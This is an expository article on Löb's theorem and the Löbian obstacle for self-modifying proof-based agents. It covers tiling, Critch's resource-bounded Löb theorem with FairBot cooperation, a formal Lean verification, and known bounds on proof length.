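# Löb's theorem and self-trust in agents with limited computation or probabilistic beliefs

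## What is the Löbian obstacle, and what does it mean for an agent to tile?

Löb's theorem is about what a formal theory can prove about its own proofs. Martin Hugo Löb published it in 1955, answering a question Leon Henkin had posed in 1952. Roughly, a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this statement has a proof in this theory, then it is true" only for statements it already proves. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that this causes a problem for an artificial agent that rewrites itself.

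Suppose an agent acts only when it has a proof that the action is good, and it is considering whether to replace itself with a better version that also acts only on proofs. To approve the replacement, the agent seems to need the premise that whatever the new version proves is true. If both versions use the same consistent theory, Löb's theorem implies that the agent cannot prove this premise. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. It arose for ideal agents with unlimited time to search for proofs. Whether it also applies to agents that must stop searching at some point, or that believe things only to a degree, depends on details of the theorem's proof and of the agent model.

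### What a theory can prove about its own proofs

Let T be a formal theory (a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference) that is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The sentences of T are about numbers, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to assign a code number to every formula and every proof, so that "p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x" is itself a statement about numbers. We write □φ for the statement, inside T, that φ has a proof in T, and T ⊢ φ for the statement, made outside T, that T proves φ.

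Now take all the statements of the form □φ → φ, one for each φ. Together they make up the soundness schema for T, by which a theory would vouch for its own proofs. Anyone who believes the axioms of arithmetic will believe every one of these statements too. T itself proves some of them for a trivial reason. It proves that 2 + 2 = 4, and so it also proves "if '2 + 2 = 4' has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 4", since a conditional follows from its own consequent. Löb's theorem is that there are no other cases:

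If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The proof relies on three facts about □. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts that Löb stated them in the same paper to replace a more complicated list from David Hilbert and Paul Bernays in 1939.

- *Necessitation*: if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ. Checking a proof is a mechanical task, and T is strong enough to carry out the check.
- *Distribution*: T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Put a proof of φ → ψ next to a proof of φ, add one line, and the result is a proof of ψ.
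- *Internal necessitation*: T ⊢ □φ → □□φ. This is necessitation again, but now as a theorem of T rather than a fact about T.

The argument also uses Gödel's diagonal lemma to construct a self-referential sentence. For any property that T can express, the lemma gives a sentence that T proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. Assuming that T ⊢ □φ → φ, the argument runs as follows.

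1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). In words, L amounts to "if I have a proof, then φ".
2. T ⊢ L → (□L → φ), which is one half of step 1.
3. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation.
4. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → φ), by distribution.
5. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □φ), by distribution again.
6. T ⊢ □L → □□L, by internal necessitation.
7. T ⊢ □L → □φ, from steps 5 and 6.
8. T ⊢ □L → φ, from step 7 and the assumption.
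9. T ⊢ L, from step 8 and the other half of step 1.
10. T ⊢ □L, by necessitation.
11. T ⊢ φ, from steps 8 and 10.

The assumption enters only at step 8, where it turns "φ has a proof" into φ. The earlier steps hold for any φ, true or false. The argument also doesn't depend on how one codes formulas or what counts as a proof. Arbital's *Löb's theorem*, an article in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, points out that the theorem holds for every predicate that meets the three conditions, not only the standard one. So anyone who hopes to escape the theorem with a more realistic notion of proof or belief has to say which of the three conditions that notion fails, or why the self-referential sentence is no longer available.

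Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem when φ is a contradiction, ⊥. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ then means that T proves no contradiction, and by Löb's theorem T can prove this only if T proves ⊥, that is, only if T is inconsistent. Löb's theorem also answers Henkin's question, which was whether T proves a sentence B that expresses its own provability, so that T ⊢ B ↔ □B. T does prove B, because one half of that equivalence is □B → B.

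Provability differs from knowledge. Most logics of knowledge have an axiom that whatever is known is true. The corresponding principle for provability is the soundness schema, which T cannot prove in general, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against conflating the two. This does not cast doubt on arithmetic, since every theorem of PA is true of the natural numbers. A person can see this from outside PA, but PA cannot prove it in general, ahead of the particular proofs.

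### Where the agent needs the missing premise

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated self-modification as a special case of building another agent. An agent that wants a road to some city could fit itself with stronger arms for lifting the paving stones. It comes to the same thing if the agent builds a second creature with the same goal and stronger arms, and lets that creature take its place. The first agent is the predecessor, A1, and the second is the successor, A0. (The numbers count down, for a reason that will become clear.)

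Let G be the goal and let N stand for "nothing of consequence happens". To keep matters simple, let A0 act at most once. For each action a open to A0, let Safe(a) abbreviate "if A0 performs a, then G or N". The design of A0 includes a rule: perform a only after finding a proof in T of Safe(a). A1 obeys the same sort of rule for its own actions, and building A0 is one of those. It may build A0, then, only if it can prove in T that doing so leads to G or N. This is the proof it would like to give:

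1. For every action a, if A0 performs a, then □Safe(a).
2. If A0 performs no action, then N.
3. For every action a, □Safe(a) → Safe(a).
4. Hence, for every action a, if A0 performs a, then Safe(a), and so G or N.
5. Hence building A0 leads to G or N.

A1 can establish the first premise by inspecting A0's design, for instance by verifying that the motors stay still until a proof checker has accepted a proof. The second premise is also a matter of engineering. The third, by contrast, is the soundness schema for T, applied to statements about safety. It is the only premise that lets A1 infer "this is safe" from "A0 has proved that this is safe".

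By Löb's theorem, T proves premise 3 for a given action only if T proves outright that the action is safe. A1 could in principle prove each of A0's possible actions safe in advance, but then it would be doing A0's reasoning for it. Moreover, if T proved Safe(a) for every a, A0's own search would eventually find the same proofs, and its rule for screening out bad actions would allow every action. If A0 then performed a harmful one, T would have proved a falsehood. So if A0 would perform some harmful action once its rule allowed it, a sound theory has no proof of premise 3 for even a cleverer A1 to find.

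A1 does not check A0's actions one at a time because a predecessor must be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that if the parent could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be smarter in any useful sense. They contrasted a military drone, which engineers can verify against a list of rules of engagement, with an artificial general that has to run a whole war. People would want such a general precisely because they cannot list its good moves beforehand. In the 2013 model, the principle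 means that A1 may reason about A0's actions only collectively, under the quantifier "for every action a".

### Tiling

The word "tiling" comes from a repeated pattern, in which one agent approves building a similar agent, which approves another, and so on. A property tiles if agents that have it do not choose to remove it from their successors. The property might be a goal, a way of weighing evidence, or a reliance on proofs in T. According to *Tiling Agents*, an entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this work first appeared, trust between such agents in a deterministic logical setting would come from a formal proof that every later agent's conclusions will be true. The Löbian obstacle is that this proof fails.

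Yudkowsky and Herreshoff modeled agents that closely resemble one another because they thought most changes an AI makes to itself should leave most of it alone. It would be alarming if an agent had to adopt a different mathematics or a different goal each time it wanted a faster search routine. A real system might also improve itself in large leaps, and the model allows this, but agents shouldn't be forced to make such changes.

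One way of loosening the rule of action avoids the obstacle but leaves the agents with no safety rule. Let ψ(a) be a sentence equivalent to "Safe(a), or ψ(a) has a proof in T", and let the agents act on proofs of ψ(a) instead of proofs of Safe(a). A1 can now pass from A0's proof to its own criterion. But the definition of ψ(a) yields □ψ(a) → ψ(a), so by Löb's theorem T proves ψ(a) for every action, whether or not it proves Safe(a). The same reasoning makes Henkin's self-affirming sentence provable.

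Another version lets an agent act if T proves that the action is safe, or proves that T proves it, and so on to any finite depth. Here A1 learns only that T proves that *some* depth exists. To infer an actual depth from this, A1 again needs the soundness schema.

A blunter proposal is to give A1 explicit permission to build any successor that acts only on proofs in T. The reasoning is that the designers already believe T is sound, so the agent shouldn't have to prove it. This would work for the designs that the permission describes, but A1's approval would no longer follow from anything about the goal. If a successor departed slightly from the description, whether harmlessly or not, A1 would have neither permission to build it nor an argument for doing so. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent that approves near copies of itself by the same criterion it applies to everything else, and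 a special exemption does not provide that.

### Trusting only weaker theories

The only legitimate way for a proof-based agent to approve a successor is for the successor to use a weaker theory. Say that one theory trusts another when it proves the other's soundness schema. No consistent theory of the relevant strength trusts itself, but a stronger theory can trust a weaker one. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, where φ may contain a variable, so that one axiom covers φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. Let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1. Then T+2 trusts T+1, which trusts T.

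If A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 in T, premise 3 is an axiom for A1, so the argument works. An agent A2 that reasons in T+2 can approve A1 in the same way. But each successor must reason one level below its predecessor, so an agent that starts at T+100 can have only a hundred generations of descendants at or above T, however well they perform. The property "reasons in T+100" does not tile, because the agent can only approve a successor that lacks it.

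Starting from an infinite level does not help. Let T+ω be the theory that combines T+1, T+2 and so on. An agent using T+ω can trust each of these theories but not T+ω itself, so its first successor must use T+n for some finite n, and the level then falls with each successor as before. Logicians extend the sequence far beyond ω using infinite ordinals, but every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

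Because each successor reasons in a weaker theory, it also loses the ability to prove some theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching tree, and the tree grows new ones by a fixed rule. Every strategy eventually wins. PA proves this for each particular height of hydra, but it does not prove the general statement that covers all heights. PA+1 does, because it can pass from "for every height, PA proves the statement" to "for every height, the statement is true". An agent that reasons in PA+1 may therefore carry out a plan whose success depends on the general statement, while the successor it can approve would have to reject the same plan.

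A tower that goes up instead of down, with T₀ trusting T₁, T₁ trusting T₂, and so on without end, would keep agents from running out of levels, but the obvious way of building it is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to block the argument. In their construction, Tₙ trusts the next theory only on condition that the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. For any particular n, T₀ can check this condition, and the check succeeds if set theory is consistent. But T₀ cannot prove that the check succeeds for every n, which raising the indices would require. Each agent can now approve a successor, and none of them uses a theory weaker than T. However, T₀ can still prove that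 a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n. It concludes that the condition fails for some n, and so it proves that set theory is inconsistent. A second workaround, called parametric polymorphism, replaces the index with an unknown number. The two workarounds showed that the obstacle is not an outright impossibility, but neither was meant as a serious proposal for what an agent should believe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said that the underlying puzzles of rational coherence remained only partly solved.

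Designers have to guard against too much self-trust as well as too little. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of its environment. In their logical model, the naive approaches failed in one of two ways. Either the agent could not justify even an obviously safe rewrite of itself, or it put off an important task forever because it always concluded that a later version would do it.

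### How much Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claimed

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that the obstacle would stop anyone from building self-modifying AI, or that an agent with bounded resources and probabilistic beliefs would look like A1. Their model uses first-order logic, which fits most real environments badly, and Yudkowsky openly acknowledged that the set-up is far from any realistic system. The 2013 work extended the model to environments that the agent only partly knows and, in a way they described as very crude, to probabilities and expected utility. They left open what the basic decision rule of a self-modifying probabilistic agent should be.

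Yudkowsky started from proofs because even a small independent chance of disaster in each rewrite becomes a large one over many rewrites. At one in a thousand per rewrite, an agent that rewrites itself a thousand times has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Testing leaves some such risk at every step, but a proof does not if its axioms are true. An agent's early rewrites would also take place inside a computer chip, which is about as deterministic as engineered systems get. Soares and Fallenstein added that people already use formal methods where they want very high reliability, as in autopilot software.

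Yudkowsky used chess to defend studying unlimited agents before limited ones. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by searching the whole tree of possible games. No one can run that search, but practical chess programs grew out of the idea, and Yudkowsky argued that someone who could not describe even the unlimited player would have no hope of building a limited one. This seems a fair defence of the research, but it does not follow that a difficulty for the unlimited agent is also a difficulty for the limited one. The ideal chess player faces no obstacle, and problems begin when time is short. The Löbian obstacle, however, affects the ideal agent and concerns all the proofs there could ever be, while a limited agent only ever deals with some of them.

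The model makes two idealisations that could matter here. First, it ignores the length of proofs. □φ is true if any proof of φ exists, however long, and A0 may act on any proof. A machine that stops searching after some number of characters needs its successor to be right only about proofs shorter than that. Second, the model treats belief as all or nothing. A1 either has a proof that A0 is safe or has no grounds for building it, and it cannot be 99.9 per cent sure. Soares and Fallenstein granted that the obstacle might therefore look like an artefact of formal logic, irrelevant to agents that reason under uncertainty. They replied that many of the Gödelian difficulties had already reappeared, with little change, in the early attempts at a probabilistic logic.

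## Does Löb's theorem still hold when proofs have a length limit?

A program that searches for proofs has to stop at some point, so it can only find proofs that are short enough. We write □_k φ for the statement, inside T, that φ has a proof in T of at most k characters. Replacing □ with □_k changes more than one might expect.

Suppose the limit is a fixed number K. Then T proves □_K φ → φ for every φ. If some string of at most K characters is a proof of φ, then T proves φ, and therefore the conditional. If no such string is a proof of φ, then T proves this by a finite check, because there are only finitely many such strings, and the conditional follows because its first half is false. In particular, T proves "if 0 = 1 has a proof of at most K characters, then 0 = 1". If a bounded Löb's theorem let us infer from this that T proves 0 = 1, it would be false for any consistent T.

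Andrew Critch, a mathematician then at MIRI, gave a more general reason for doubt in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. Perhaps only an unlimited reasoner can model itself fully enough for Löb's theorem to apply, just as only an infinite set can have a part as large as the whole and only an infinitely detailed picture can contain complete smaller copies of itself.

Critch proved that the theorem still holds when the limit varies. His version concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and T must prove the relevant conditional for all k in a single proof. Checking every string within the limit no longer helps, because no finite check covers every k.

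### Two programs that wait for each other

The case that motivated Critch is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once between two programs, each of which can read the other's source code before it chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Each program does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

Barasz and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied such programs assuming unlimited proof search. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. They used Löb's theorem to show that two FairBots cooperate. But FairBot can't be implemented as a program, because no program can decide for every statement whether PA proves it.

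FairBot_k searches all strings of up to k characters, in alphabetical order, for a valid proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. With k = 10, it defects even against a program that always cooperates, because ten characters are too few to prove anything interesting. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough to prove that such a simple program cooperates.

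When FairBot_k plays a copy of itself, each copy cooperates only if it first finds a proof that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what the program would do in this case, giving them about five minutes to discuss it in small groups. Around 95 per cent guessed that the search would end without finding a proof and the program would defect.

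For large k, two copies of FairBot_k cooperate, although three arguments wrongly suggest that their search for a proof will find nothing. The most common argument is that the proof leads to a regress. To prove that the other copy cooperates, one would have to prove that it proves that the first copy proves, and so on, and no such proof fits within k characters. The second argument is that the code seems to allow both outcomes, since both copies cooperate if there is a proof and defect if there is none, so it is unclear how a proof could single out one outcome. The third is that solving the problem for small k and working upwards doesn't help, because FairBot_k's choice depends only on what FairBot_k does, not on what versions with smaller k do.

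### What the theorem says

Critch first gave the result in a preprint, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published the final version as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Let p(k) be a formula of T with one free variable k, and let f be a computable function on the natural numbers that never decreases and grows fast enough, in a sense to be made precise. The theorem is this:

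If T ⊢ for all k > k₁, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k), for some number k₁,

then T ⊢ for all k > k₂, p(k), for some number k₂.

The hypothesis is that p(k) is self-fulfilling for large k, meaning that a proof of it within the length limit set by f would make it true. According to *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch could not rely on Pavel Pudlák's earlier work on proofs of consistency up to a limit because it did not quite apply to programs whose code refers to the lengths of proofs about them.

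The theorem measures proof length in characters so that the search for a proof is finite. There are infinitely many three-line proofs, since a line can hold a formula of any size, and a program that tried them all would never stop. The character count also includes the statement at the end of the proof, so a proof of p(k) contains the numeral for k and is at least as long as that numeral.

Critch and colleagues list four assumptions about the proof system.

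- *T can express every computable function.* Without this, T could not describe what FairBot_k does, or what a proof checker does.
- *T can write the number k in about lg k characters*, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. In the barest notation for arithmetic, the numeral for k is a zero with k successor signs, and merely mentioning the limit would use it up. In binary, 10^100 takes 333 digits.
- *T allows abbreviations in the middle of a proof.* A long expression that comes up repeatedly then has to be written out only once.
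- *T can check its own proofs cheaply.* If a proof has n characters, T can prove that it is a valid proof, using at most e(n) characters. Critch and colleagues take e(n) to be a constant times n, although the 2019 theorem allows any increasing computable function.

The first three are easy to arrange in an extension of PA, but the fourth is a substantive claim about how efficiently a theory can describe its own proofs.

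If e is linear, "fast enough" means that f(k) eventually exceeds every constant multiple of lg k. To see why some such condition is needed, let p(k) be the false statement k ≠ k, and let f(k) be half of lg k. No proof of p(k) has f(k) characters or fewer, because the numeral for k alone is longer. T can prove this, so it proves □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, and without the growth condition the theorem would yield a contradiction. Critch and colleagues define the condition as f(k) > c lg k for *some* positive constant c and all large k, which this example satisfies, but the argument requires it for every c. Their own applications meet this stronger condition, since they use f(k) = k or f(k) = k/2.

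### How the proof stays within the limit

The proof has the same steps as the ordinary one, but with a length limit on every box. The sentence L, "if L has a proof, then φ", becomes a formula L(k), "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". This second limit, g(k), must grow faster than lg k but slowly enough to leave room below f(k). To construct L(k), Critch needed a form of the diagonal lemma that allows a free variable, so that a single formula's instance at each k refers to itself.

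The argument relies mostly on three facts about lengths. We write s(k) for a small length, equal to a constant plus a constant multiple of lg k. The constants may differ from one use to the next.

- *Instances.* Suppose that T proves "for every k, φ(k)". To prove φ(k) for a particular k, one repeats that proof, whose length is fixed, and writes the numeral for k a fixed number of times. The total is s(k).
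- *Distribution.* The proof of ψ is as long as the proofs of φ → ψ and φ together, plus one further line, which costs s(k) for the statements below.
- *Internal necessitation.* T ⊢ □_n φ → □_e(n) □_n φ. If φ has a proof of n characters, then a proof of e(n) characters shows that it does.

T itself proves these facts for all k together. Each line of the argument below holds for every sufficiently large k.

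1. T ⊢ L(k) ↔ (□_g(k) L(k) → p(k)), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ □_s(k) (L(k) → (□_g(k) L(k) → p(k))), because step 1 has one proof for all k and each instance adds only a small cost.
3. T ⊢ □_g(k) L(k) → □_a(k) (□_g(k) L(k) → p(k)), by distribution, with a(k) = g(k) + s(k).
4. T ⊢ □_g(k) L(k) → □_b(k) □_g(k) L(k), by internal necessitation, with b(k) = e(g(k)).
5. T ⊢ □_g(k) L(k) → □_h(k) p(k), by distribution, with h(k) = a(k) + b(k) + s(k).
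6. T ⊢ □_g(k) L(k) → □_f(k) p(k), because h(k) is at most f(k) once k is large.
7. T ⊢ □_g(k) L(k) → p(k), by the hypothesis of the theorem.
8. T ⊢ L(k), by the other half of step 1.
9. T ⊢ □_g(k) L(k). Step 8 has one proof that covers all large k, so each L(k) has a proof of length s(k), and g(k) eventually exceeds s(k).
10. T ⊢ p(k), from steps 7 and 9.

g(k) must be large enough to hold a proof of L(k) (step 9), but small enough that checking a proof of that size still fits under f(k) (step 6). For f(k) = k and checking that scales linearly with proof length, g(k) = (lg k)² works. When k is 2^100, this g allows 10,000 characters, while f allows more than 10^30.

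For a general checking cost e, f(k) must grow faster than e(c lg k) for every constant c, so the fourth assumption is important. If checking a proof of n characters took 2^n characters, e(c lg k) would be k^c, and the argument would fail for FairBot_k because its limit is only k.

Steps 6 and 9 compare growth rates inside T, so T must be able to prove that f grows fast. Let f(k) = k as long as no number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in T. Once there is such a number, let f(k) be n₀ plus half of lg k, where n₀ is the first such number. If T is consistent, f(k) is always k, but T cannot prove this. Now let p(k) state that no number n with 2^(2^n) ≤ k codes a proof of a contradiction. If p(k) failed for a large k, f(k) would be less than the length of the numeral for k, so p(k) would have no proof within the limit. This argument works inside T, so T proves the hypothesis of the theorem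 for all large k. The conclusion would then give T a proof of its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists "internal domination" among the things that still have to be established when applying Critch's theorem to a specific proof system. For f(k) = k, the comparison is straightforward once T has a proved bound on how much work checking takes.

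### Why the two copies cooperate

Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, the search will find it and FairBot_k will cooperate. This follows from the code, and T can prove it for all k in one short proof. That is the hypothesis of the theorem, so T proves p(k) for every k above some k₂. Since T proves only true statements about what programs output, both copies cooperate for these k, and their code allows this only if they found a proof.

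The proof avoids the regress by using the self-referential formula L(k) instead of following the chain of one copy proving things about the other. The proof that FairBot_k cooperates consists of a fixed part and some numerals for k. Doubling k doubles the space available but adds only one binary digit to each numeral, so the proof fits once k is large enough. Mutual defection is then impossible, even if the code seems to allow it, because it would require that no proof of cooperation exists within the limit.

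Critch and colleagues concede that L(k) is hard to relate to anything the programs do, and they ask whether another proof could avoid it. Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem, has a proof that needs no such formula. The theorem that leads to cooperation can also lead to defection. If a program instead cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, the theorem shows that two copies with a large limit defect. In both cases, the programs are built to make a statement true if they find a proof of it, and the theorem implies that the statement is true.

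If T is sound, FairBot_k cannot be exploited, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a sound T proves only true statements. The two programs don't have to be exact copies to cooperate. Critch showed that two FairBots with different limits also cooperate once both limits are past some threshold, provided each program may search slightly beyond its nominal limit to allow for the size of its input. The freedom to choose f is useful here because a proof that both programs cooperate has to leave room for the few extra lines that extract the statement each program is searching for.

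In 2021, Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. Critch's article, published two years earlier, had not filled this gap because the paper's results cover a whole family of programs, of which FairBot is the simplest. In 2022, Critch and colleagues still thought it unclear whether the existing logic was enough to give bounded versions of all these results.

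The theorem also gives no bound on how long the search takes. Trying strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the length of the proof being sought. But the theorem's own proof doesn't depend on that order. Critch and colleagues point out that two programs that happened to try the right string first would finish in a tiny fraction of a second, and they conjecture that a version with a cleverer search could run on an ordinary computer.

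### Could the threshold be a nonstandard number?

In July 2016, Patrick Stevens objected to the fourth version of Critch's preprint. In *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, Stevens (2016) accepted that the theorem might be true and its proof correct, but argued that it might not apply to any program one could run.

The objection relies on nonstandard models of PA, which are structures other than the natural numbers in which PA's axioms are also true. These models contain 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by elements larger than every ordinary number. Some of those elements satisfy the formula for "codes a proof", although the "proofs" they code would be infinitely long if written out. No list of first-order axioms for arithmetic excludes such models, so Stevens asked what happens if the agent is "working in" one of them. By the theorem, there is a threshold above which the programs cooperate,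 but in a nonstandard model that threshold might be one of the extra elements. Cooperation would then be guaranteed only for infinitely long searches, and a real FairBot_k would stop searching before then and defect.

This argument puts the threshold in the wrong place. In the formula that Stevens quotes, "there is a k̂" stands outside the claims about what T proves. The formula means that, for some number k̂, T proves the sentence "for all k greater than k̂, p(k)". Writing that sentence requires a numeral for k̂, and only ordinary numbers have numerals. Stevens moves the whole formula into the model and lets k̂ range over the model's elements, which changes the formula's meaning. The proof also shows that the threshold depends on the constants in s(k) and the lengths of a few specific proofs, all of which are finite.

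An ordinary threshold would exist even if T proved only the weaker statement that p(k) holds for all k above some number. The natural numbers are a model of PA, so the statement is true of them, and the threshold there must be an ordinary number. In a nonstandard model, the threshold might be nonstandard.

Stevens's summary of the theorem also measures proofs in lines, which makes the worry about nonstandard models more serious. A nonstandard model may contain a "proof" of three lines, one of which is infinitely long. But if length is measured in characters and k is an ordinary number, every string of at most k characters has an ordinary code, and the same strings are proofs in every model. FairBot_k also does the same thing in every model, since it always halts.

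Critch posted a fifth version of the preprint on 24 August 2016, a month after Stevens wrote. The theorem of the 2019 article, as Critch and colleagues restate it, explicitly makes the threshold a natural number and again places it outside the claim that T proves something. The restated theorem also requires the hypothesis only from some k₁ onward, whereas the version Stevens quotes requires it for every k. Specifying that the threshold is a natural number removes the ambiguity and answers the objection. Stevens was right, however, that a threshold which merely exists may be of no use to someone building an agent. The threshold could be a natural number and still be far beyond any search a computer could make.

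### A proved bound on the cost of checking

Until recently, the bounded Löb theorem rested on assumptions about an unspecified proof system. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved it for a specific system. That system is PA with two extra constants, for "cooperate" and "defect", and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

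They did not have to assume any of Critch's four conditions. An extension of PA can express every computable function, binary numerals keep numbers short, and their proof doesn't use abbreviations. They proved that the work of checking a proof grows at most polynomially with the proof's length, where Critch assumed linear growth. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, their system can prove that such a proof exists in a number of symbols bounded by a polynomial in n of degree 16. The system also proves the corresponding conditional for all k together, as step 4 of the argument requires.

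A polynomial is enough because the argument only checks short proofs. It applies e to g(k), which can be a power of lg k, and any fixed power of lg k is eventually smaller than k. With g(k) = (lg k)², however, the degree-16 bound gives (lg k)^32, which does not drop below k until k passes 2^256, or about 10^77, even ignoring constants. A slower-growing g would lower this figure, and checking may take much less than the bound allows. Still, the bound shows only that cooperation occurs once k is large enough, and gives no reason to expect it at proof-length limits small enough to search exhaustively.

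The formalisation has about 159,000 lines, about 96,000 of them for the bound on checking. Duclaux and colleagues first proved the theorem, and the cooperation of two FairBots, assuming such a bound, and then proved the bound. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions and the statements of the theorems. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, but readers still have to check that the definitions mean what they should. The researchers reduced these to ten, on top of an existing library of formalised logic.

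Their version of the theorem also applies more directly to the search, because its conclusion is that for every k above the threshold, p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, which is exactly what FairBot_k looks for. The limit and the threshold are ordinary natural numbers throughout, so nonstandard numbers are no longer a concern, at least for this system.

Nobody has calculated the threshold. Levine lists as an open problem finding an explicit k above which two FairBots cooperate, for a specific system and way of coding proofs. He also asks a more general question about ordinary Löb's theorem: if □φ → φ has a proof of n symbols, how long can the shortest proof of φ be? A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, in his words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". He suggests starting with a weak system and two simple programs, and tabulating the smallest limit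 at which they cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues also found cases that the bounded theorem does not decide. They settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs. In the other nine, one program would have to prove that another program's search fails, which may take a longer proof than the limit allows. For example, a program might search up to k characters for a proof that it defects against a copy of itself, then cooperate if it finds one and defect if it doesn't. If T is sound, the program cannot find such a proof, because finding it would make the program cooperate and the proof's conclusion false. The program therefore defects. T can prove this by checking every string up to the limit, but any such proof is longer than k characters.

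## How far can an agent with a proof limit trust a copy of itself?

If a successor searches only for proofs of up to k characters, its predecessor can trust those proofs, which was not possible in the 2013 model. For any particular k, T proves □_k φ → φ by a finite check of all strings of up to k characters. The predecessor A1 can therefore approve the successor A0 by the argument that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted to use.

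But this check is impractically long. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of up to 100 characters, so a proof that deals with them one at a time has more than 10^170 characters. A1 would have to write out this whole proof to trust a successor whose own proofs are limited to 100 characters. The check would also violate the Vingean principle, because going through every proof that A0 could find amounts to doing A0's reasoning in advance. A proof limit therefore helps only if T has a much shorter proof of the same conclusion.

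### How long the guarantee has to be

Logicians have studied this question for the case where φ is a contradiction. Con(n) is the statement in T that no T-proof of at most n characters proves a contradiction, which is the same as □_n ⊥ → ⊥. In an unpublished 1979 manuscript, Harvey Friedman proved that T has no very short proof of Con(n) and asked whether T has one of polynomial length, meaning a length that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Pavel Pudlák showed in 1986 that the answer is yes for many theories. *The Lengths of Proofs* (Pudlák 1998) gives both results with their conditions.

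- *Lower bound.* Let T be consistent and contain Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory without induction. Suppose also that each axiom of T has a short certificate, which a computer can check in polynomial time, showing that it is an axiom. Then there is a constant ε > 0 such that every proof of Con(n) in T has more than n^ε characters.
- *Upper bound.* Let T have finitely many axioms and be sequential, which means roughly that it can code any finite sequence of its objects. Then T has a proof of Con(n) of polynomial length.

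PA has infinitely many axioms, one induction axiom for each formula, but Pudlák extended the upper bound to PA and to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF). But if a conjecture in Pudlák (2016), *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, is right, some other theories with infinitely many axioms have no polynomial-length proofs of their own Con(n).

The two bounds are close for finitely axiomatised sequential theories if a proof may also name any object already proved to exist. The shortest proof of Con(n) then has between c₁n/(log n)² and c₂n characters, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

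The lower bound comes from Gödel's own argument, with lengths attached. As before, e(n) is the cost of checking a proof of n characters.

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence D(n) that T proves equivalent to "D(n) has no proof of at most n characters".
2. Suppose D(n) had such a proof. T could then prove, in about e(n) characters, that this proof exists. But D(n) implies that it doesn't exist, so T would have a proof of a contradiction with roughly n + e(n) characters.
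3. T is consistent, so every proof of D(n) has more than n characters.
4. T can carry out step 2 itself. If m is the length of that contradiction, T proves Con(m) → D(n), and the proof is very short, at most a power of log n.
5. Adding this short proof to any proof of Con(m) gives a proof of D(n). So every proof of Con(m) has at least nearly n characters.

The lower bound depends on how fast e grows. If checking a proof of n characters takes n² characters, a proof of Con(m) needs at least about √m characters. Friedman (2017), in *Goedel's Second*, recalls that in 1979 he assumed this quadratic growth and applied it twice, which gave a lower bound of m^(1/4). He later saw that applying it once is enough, and that checking probably takes little more than n characters, which would make the lower bound almost linear in m. The degree-16 polynomial that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their system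 would guarantee only the sixteenth root of m.

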